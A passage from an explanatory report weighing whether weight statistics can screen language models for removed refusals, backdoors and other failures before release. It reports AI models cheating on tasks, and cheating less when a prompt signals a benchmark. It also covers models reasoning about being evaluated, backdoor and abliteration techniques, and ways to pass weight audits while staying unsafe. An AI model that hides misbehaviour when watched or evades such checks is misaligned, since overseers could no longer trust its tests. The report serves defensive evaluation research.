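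The abliterated Gemma model shows why a reference helps. Its editor had tilted the refusal direction without bringing the two groups of prompts closer together, and the scan found the new direction. Messenger's optional second step compares the direction with one from the original model, and fails the candidate if their cosine similarity is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%. Messenger reports that this step catches the Gemma model. But at the layer the scan would select, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, so the model passes there. It fails only at other layers, where the similarity fell as low as 0.70.

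Hurtado ran both versions of this scan on the larger collection. Without a reference, it detected 35% of the altered models in held-out families, with 6% false positives. Adding the reference raised detection to only 42% and false positives to 20%. The activation gap ρ detected 83% on its own, probably because it measures every candidate along the reference's refusal direction.

Neither of Messenger's steps detects DarkIdol, because its separation and direction are nearly unchanged. Comparing weights might work better on such models. Hurtado found that E₁ stayed high in six Qwen models that ordinary fine-tuning had made compliant.

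Mistral's official model complied with 95% of the harmful requests, and the scan correctly flagged it although nobody had altered it. Any audit based on differences would pass this model if it were its own reference, because such an audit detects only alterations.

### False references and harmless edits

Both of Hurtado's measures assume that the reference is the true original. If an uploader names an already altered model as the original, the comparison may find little change, and in two such trials the altered model passed. Naming the wrong reference by mistake is less serious. Comparing an altered chat model with the base model from before chat training lowered E₁ from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to detect the edit.

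Hurtado therefore recommends that publishers sign a *hash* of each release, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file does. If someone presents a copy as the official release, comparing its hash with the signed one shows whether it is, without any spectra. However, a hash doesn't show how an openly modified version differs from the original, and it changes even when a model is only converted to another file format.

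The comparison should also cover files other than the weights. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) describes hashing every file of two official models and their abliterated copies. The Gemma copy came with an older chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. A difference in behaviour between the two Gemma versions could therefore come from the template rather than the edit.

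Harmless edits can look much like harmful ones. With the threshold fitted to all 94 models, the audit wrongly flagged five of the 37 harmless ones (three of 26 fine-tunes and two of nine merges). Strengthening a model's refusals also leaves a concentrated change. After Hurtado used a published method to strengthen refusals in an abliterated model, the model refused every harmful request, but its E₁ was still 1.0. None of the 37 harmless models had strengthened refusals, so the false positive rate could be higher where such models are common.

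Deliberate evasion has succeeded too: Hurtado produced a Qwen2.5-1.5B model that passed both measures while giving unsafe replies to all 20 held-out harmful prompts.

### Backdoor detection in the TrojAI programme

A test that works from the weights would be more valuable for finding backdoors than missing refusals, because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, while asking a harmful question is enough to reveal a missing refusal. The largest effort to build such a test for backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the programme's results from several years of competitive rounds.

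Most of its weight-based detectors learned from examples. One team trained a classifier on norms, ranks, singular values and other statistics from each layer of models labelled clean or poisoned. Its AUROC was 0.99 in two rounds on malware detection and 0.95 in a round on language models, but only 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in a third malware round. The classifier also made some wrong predictions with very high confidence.

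Another team trained a linear classifier directly on the weights, with and without subtracting a reference model. The table gives the AUROC.

| Round | Reference subtracted | Not subtracted | Best other detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
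| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Subtraction helped in three rounds and made little or no difference in the others, a much smaller effect than in Zhong and Raghunathan's test. This is probably because the classifier was trained on many labelled models of the same design. Subtracting the same numbers from every model only shifts a linear classifier's inputs, and training can offset that shift by adjusting the classifier's constant term. Any gain must therefore come from how subtraction interacts with the rescaling of the weights. A reference matters more for someone who has a single unfamiliar model and no such labelled collection.

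Subtraction also requires the two models to share an ancestor. The neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them. Two networks trained from different random starts therefore have no matching neurons, and subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Sorting each matrix's entries by size avoids the mismatch but discards the entries' positions. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a small digit classifier trained from scratch, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for a fine-tuned ResNet, whose neurons were already aligned.

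Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models with a reference set, but is much less effective on large ones. A large network has so many spare weights that a backdoor can be spread thinly among them. Larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples, which may partly explain the decline. As models grew, *trigger inversion*, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, became more successful than weight analysis. It needs far more computation but can produce the trigger as evidence, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability.

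LoRA adapters are easier to inspect because these small files contain only the low-rank change to a model, so there is no need to subtract the original weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each adapter with 20 spectral statistics, five for each of the four attention matrices. Its classifier made no errors on unseen adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the size of the weight change perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters in one set for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The size and shape of a change also depend on the learning rate and the length of training, so a threshold from one collection of adapters may not suit another.

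### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that there are some backdoors no practical test can detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application very slightly. A backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

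The first construction works for any classifier, but it guarantees that the alteration stays hidden only from an inspector who can query the model and cannot read its weights. It relies on digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key. The altered model behaves differently only when its input contains a valid signature, so an inspector without the key cannot find an input on which the original and altered models disagree.

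The second result does, but only for two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from untampered ones, even given the weights and training data.

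A reference does not help when the backdoor is present from the start of training, because no clean earlier version exists. The weights of an honestly trained model would differ from the suspect model's anyway, because training started from different random numbers. Checking the training process could help, for example if the customer supplied the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. If the inspector has the weights, their proof covers only two simple models, and nobody has proved the same for the training of a full transformer. The proof rules out a test that works on every kind of network, but it doesn't rule out detecting cruder backdoors like those in TrojAI.

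*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on what attackers can plant by poisoning training data. If the secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure must learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover the rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard to plant. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. The result does not contradict the undetectable constructions, which plant the backdoor by other means, and it does not give defenders a way to obtain examples of an unknown trigger.

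## Whether the evidence justifies screening models before release

A screening test doesn't have to catch every backdoor to be worth running, but it must catch failures that cheaper or more direct tests miss. It must also avoid flagging too many sound models and work on models unlike those used to set its threshold. A strong correlation between a measure and a failure in one study doesn't show that the measure meets any of these conditions.

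How strict the conditions are depends on what happens to a flagged model. If a developer or regulator blocks its release, a false alarm holds up a sound model. If a developer uses the test to choose which layers, tokens or checkpoints to examine more closely, a false alarm wastes some computing time. If someone who has downloaded a model uses the test to check whether the copy has been altered, a false alarm may only mean downloading another copy.

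### How the number of bad models changes the result

Suppose a test catches 90% of bad models and wrongly flags 11% of sound ones, as Hurtado's audit for removed refusals did on held-out model families. If a share π of all models is bad, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\text{correct flags} = \frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi + 0.11\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 models.

| Bad models | Bad models flagged | Sound models flagged | Flags that are correct | Bad models among those cleared |
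| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 109 | 8% | 1 of 882 |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 of 811 |
| 500 | 450 | 55 | 89% | 50 of 495 |

If 10 models are bad, about 12 of every 13 flags are wrong. If 500 are bad, most flags are right, but one in ten of the models that pass is bad, so passing is weaker evidence that a model is good.

Whether to act on a flag also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the top row, blocking every flagged model stops 9 bad releases and 109 sound ones. Blocking is worthwhile there only if a bad release does at least 12 times as much harm as holding back a sound model. In the bottom row, it is worthwhile even if a bad release does only an eighth as much harm as holding back a sound model.

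The same test looks much better for choosing which models to study more closely. In the top row, an inspector who examined only the 118 flagged models would find 9 of the 10 bad ones with about an eighth of the work. This assumes that the closer test works and takes much more work than the scan, which isn't the case for removed refusals.

The error rates are uncertain. Hurtado's 95% interval for false positives runs from 3% to 22%, or 30 to 218 false alarms among the 990 sound models. An inspector also seldom knows how many models are bad. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Many uploaders advertise this, though, so the figure is little help in estimating how many copies presented as unmodified have been altered.

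Scanning a model layer by layer adds another source of false alarms. LLaMA-2-7B, for example, has 32 layers with seven large matrices each, or 224 in all. If a test wrongly flags one sound matrix in 1,000, and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one matrix in about 20% of sound models. A rule that fails a model for any flagged matrix therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a test of one matrix.

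### Models that behave differently when they suspect a test

A static measure gives the same result whether or not a model can recognise a test, because nobody runs the model. This advantage over behavioural testing has become more valuable in the past year. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. A Chinese news report on the same findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

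A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment using a task on which two Anthropic models were known to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

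Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside Mythos 5.2. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored that high on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so a reader of the audit can't correct for it.

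All this is a good reason to want a test that doesn't depend on behaviour, but it isn't evidence that any existing weight measure is such a test. None of the studies of tail exponents, correlation traps or outliers compared models that behave consistently with models that behave well only when watched. The closest evidence comes from backdoors, which also stay hidden during ordinary testing. The TrojAI programme found that weight analysis became much less effective at detecting them as models grew.

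Forward-pass measures keep only part of the advantage, because a model that recognises the chosen inputs as a test may process them differently. Behavioural tests can still expose changes, as one did in Fable 5.2 by comparing the model's behaviour on a task with and without one extra line. Such a comparison needs at least one version of the task that the model does not recognise as a test, and these versions may become harder to write.

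### Direct tests and training to the threshold

Developers can test more directly for most of the failures that researchers have linked to weight anomalies. They can round the model to 4 bits and measure the effect, check for overfitting with newly written questions, or try a set of jailbreaks. These tests measure the failure itself, whereas choosing models for quantization by several of the outlier statistics would have led to the wrong choices. Scanning weights before release is justified only if it finds something these tests miss, or saves work when there are too many cases to examine closely, as checking embedding norms does for under-trained tokens.

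A fixed threshold for release creates another difficulty, because a developer can change many weight statistics without changing the model's behaviour. The feed-forward block of a Llama-style model makes this easy, because one of its two expanded copies of the input, u, is a plain matrix product. Writing g for the other copy, coordinate j of the output is

$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,g_k\,u_k$$

Dividing column k of the down-projection W by 10 and multiplying row k of the matrix that produces u by 10 leaves every output unchanged. In a made-up example, an unusually large down-projection weight of 1.5 becomes 0.15, while row entries near 0.02 rise to about 0.2. A model that exceeded a limit on its largest weight could now pass, despite being just as fragile.

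This trick doesn't hide a massive activation, since the block's output is unchanged. Rotating the hidden states, as *QuaRot* does to help quantization, would spread the activation out too. Spectral measures can detect some changes that a limit on single weights misses, but a developer could add a penalty for a bad spectrum to the training objective and train weights that pass. The failure could remain after the warning sign was gone. Hurtado has already built one unsafe model that passes both parts of the audit for removed refusals.

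This can happen without cheating, for example when a developer trains ten versions and releases the one with the best score. A regulator could keep the measure secret, but a developer whose release has been blocked will reasonably ask why.

Casper and colleagues point out that a developer cannot reliably stop people using copies of an open model they already have, which is a reason for more caution before release. When users found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o was excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. A missed failure therefore does more harm in an open model, and a developer might accept many more false alarms to avoid one. This is a reason to test a flagged model more thoroughly before release. It supports blocking the model on the flag alone only if no more thorough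 test exists, and in that case nobody could tell which of the 118 flagged models in the earlier example were the nine bad ones.

### What developers already measure during training

Some developers already use these measures on their own unfinished models, where a false alarm does little harm. Bielik's developers used WeightWatcher this way on Bielik 11B v2, a Polish language model. They expanded Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 50 by duplicating some of its layers, then trained it on another 198 billion tokens. Later, they trained it on 72,000 examples that each pair a preferred reply with a worse one.

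In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) ran WeightWatcher on each checkpoint from this last stage, looking for layers whose tail exponent fell outside the range from 2 to 6 as possible signs of too much or too little training. They say the results helped them adjust training and choose between models, but they don't name a decision that the exponents changed or compare the checkpoints they chose with those they would have chosen without the exponents. The exponents also probably differed little between checkpoints, because the learning rate in this stage was very low (0.0000007 over 3,800 steps).

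The team relied on behaviour for other decisions. During the main training run, they tested checkpoints on Polish and English benchmarks, on separate machines so that the tests didn't slow training. In their experience, a drop in benchmark scores usually means there is a problem with the data and is rarely reversible. They also used benchmark scores to choose a method for merging models. The preference training was meant to improve style and formatting, not safety, so even a clear benefit from using WeightWatcher there would not have shown that it detects unsafe behaviour.

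Kurtosis has worked better as an early warning in a case where the mechanism is well understood. Training with 8-bit numbers is faster than with the usual 16-bit ones, but the 8-bit formats cover a narrow range, so large outliers can overflow it or push small values to zero. In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues (2025) used 8 bits for the matrix multiplications inside every block, including attention. Every existing design they tried *diverged*, meaning its loss suddenly rose and did not recover.

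| Design | Size | Tokens seen when the loss diverged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 390M | 0.7 billion |
| Llama 3 | 1.5B | 1.1 billion |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 6.6 billion |
| OLMo 2 | 390M | 3.3 billion |
| OLMo 2 | 1.5B | 15.9 billion |

In a comparison of a failed training run with a successful one, the failed run's loss diverged at about 15 billion tokens. The size of its gradients, which engineers commonly watch, did not spike consistently before 12 billion. But the kurtosis of its queries, keys and values was already abnormal at about 3 billion, a fifth of the way to the divergence. Stopping the run then could have saved most of the wasted computation.

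One failed run and one successful run are too few to estimate a false positive rate. Hernández-Cano and colleagues recognised the early drift by looking at the whole curve afterwards, and they don't set a threshold that would have flagged it during training. A stable period doesn't guarantee that the rest of the run will be stable, since another of their designs got through the main phase of training and then diverged once the learning rate began to fall, at about 42 billion tokens.

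They used the measure to design a more stable model, which moves normalisation from the input of each block to its output and keeps some scaling factors fixed that would otherwise grow out of control. Its kurtosis grew slowly, and a version with 1.5 billion weights trained on 420 billion tokens without diverging. At 125 billion tokens, the three variants averaged between 44.9 and 47.1 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 46.1 for a standard model trained with 16 bits. At 8 billion weights, the variants trained 35% to 40% faster.

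This works because the developer compares its own runs under known conditions and can check the warning by continuing the run. Someone who inspects a finished model has neither the earlier checkpoints nor a second run. Computing kurtosis here also requires a forward pass, so the result doesn't help with a scan that reads only the model file.

### What laws and laboratories ask for

The US state laws on frontier AI regulate how developers manage and disclose risk, but largely let them choose which technical tests to run. California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law mentions weights only as something for developers to secure against theft and unauthorised changes, and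 doesn't require anyone to examine them for defects.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are much like California's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as largely tracking the other two, with the major addition that developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

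An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the developer must provide reasonably necessary access. If a developer's own framework promised a scan of the weights, an auditor could presumably check that it took place, but the law doesn't appear to require this promise. The revenue threshold also excludes most people who fine-tune and re-upload open models, although comparing weights has worked best on altered copies.

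The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for developers of the most capable models to run state-of-the-art evaluations, such as question sets, benchmarks and adversarial testing. Developers could add an analysis of the weights, but the code doesn't require one.

Laboratories' own safety cases rest mainly on evidence other than weight anomalies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its models, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training processes it used, and an assessment of the finished models' alignment. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent external testing, test awareness and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic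 also examines its models' internal states, as the audit of Mythos 5.2 shows, but it does so while they work on a task.

*Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and reviews five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its written reasoning, its activations and circuits, its memory, and training it to be honest. It concludes that current oversight is likely to erode without intervention, and recommends investing in new techniques as fallbacks. Weight statistics are not among the five sources, but a validated weight statistic could be one of these fallbacks.

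For open models, Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved problems in five areas: filtering harmful material out of training data, training models to resist tampering, testing how models behave after tampering, releasing models in stages, and tracing where copies go and how people use them. Tampering tests, such as TamperBench, change a model's weights but measure its behaviour. A reference comparison would fit best in tracing copies, since it could help show whether an upload is the model it is presented as. None of the five areas amounts to approving or rejecting a new model because its weights look unusual.

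### A study that could validate a screen

A validation study would first choose one type of failure to detect and one use for the measure. "Unsafe" is too broad, since a measure might detect removed refusals but miss backdoors. Before anyone tested the models' behaviour, the researchers would publish the exact measure, the layers it covers, the threshold and any architectures they exclude. This would prevent them from choosing whichever layer or formula fit the results, a serious risk when each model has hundreds of matrices and a dozen statistics can be calculated for each.

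The number of sound models limits what the study can establish. If 1% of models are bad and the test catches 90% of them, at least half the flagged models will be bad only if the false positive rate is below about 0.9%. When a test flags none of n sound models, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is roughly 3/n. To show a rate below 0.9%, the study would therefore need to test about 330 sound models and flag none of them. Hurtado's audit had 37, so even with no false positives, the upper limit would have been about 8%.

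These models would also have to be independent of one another. If the study includes m models from each developer, and scores from the same developer have a correlation r, then n models carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With 200 models from 10 developers and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 30.

There aren't hundreds of independent developers of large models, so researchers would have to train most of the sample themselves, using small models. They should vary the architecture, data, optimiser, learning rate and random seed, because all of these can change a weight statistic without making the model behave badly. They could then test whether the result holds at realistic sizes on a smaller set of large public models. If it doesn't, the evidence would justify screening only small models.

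One team should plant failures in some of the bad models, and another team should look for them. Planting avoids mislabelling models that hide their failures, which could happen with behavioural tests alone. The planting team should use several methods and keep at least one out of the data used to develop the measure. It should also make harmless edits of the same size and shape to some of the sound models, so that a test that only detects editing is not mistaken for one that detects harm. For failures that nobody planted, the people who judge behaviour should not know the weight scores, and should try ordinary-looking tasks as well as obvious tests.

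The results would then need to be compared with simple baselines. Model size, architecture, developer and release date are easy to look up, and any of them might predict a failure as well as a spectrum does. A short behavioural test would be harder to beat. A weight measure for jailbreaks would have to improve on Helm and colleagues' 50 prompts, or match their precision on models that recognise the prompts. A fair comparison would count how many more bad models the inspector finds by adding the weight measure to these baselines, at the same number of false alarms.

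A screen intended to block releases would also have to catch bad models designed to pass it. To test this, the researchers would publish the threshold and then ask a separate team to produce such models with a realistic budget and without ruining the models' abilities. A screen that fails this test could still help developers find faults in their own models. The researchers should also repeat the study as training methods change, because a threshold can go out of date, much as weighted alpha stopped ranking the ResNets correctly once their weights were retrained.
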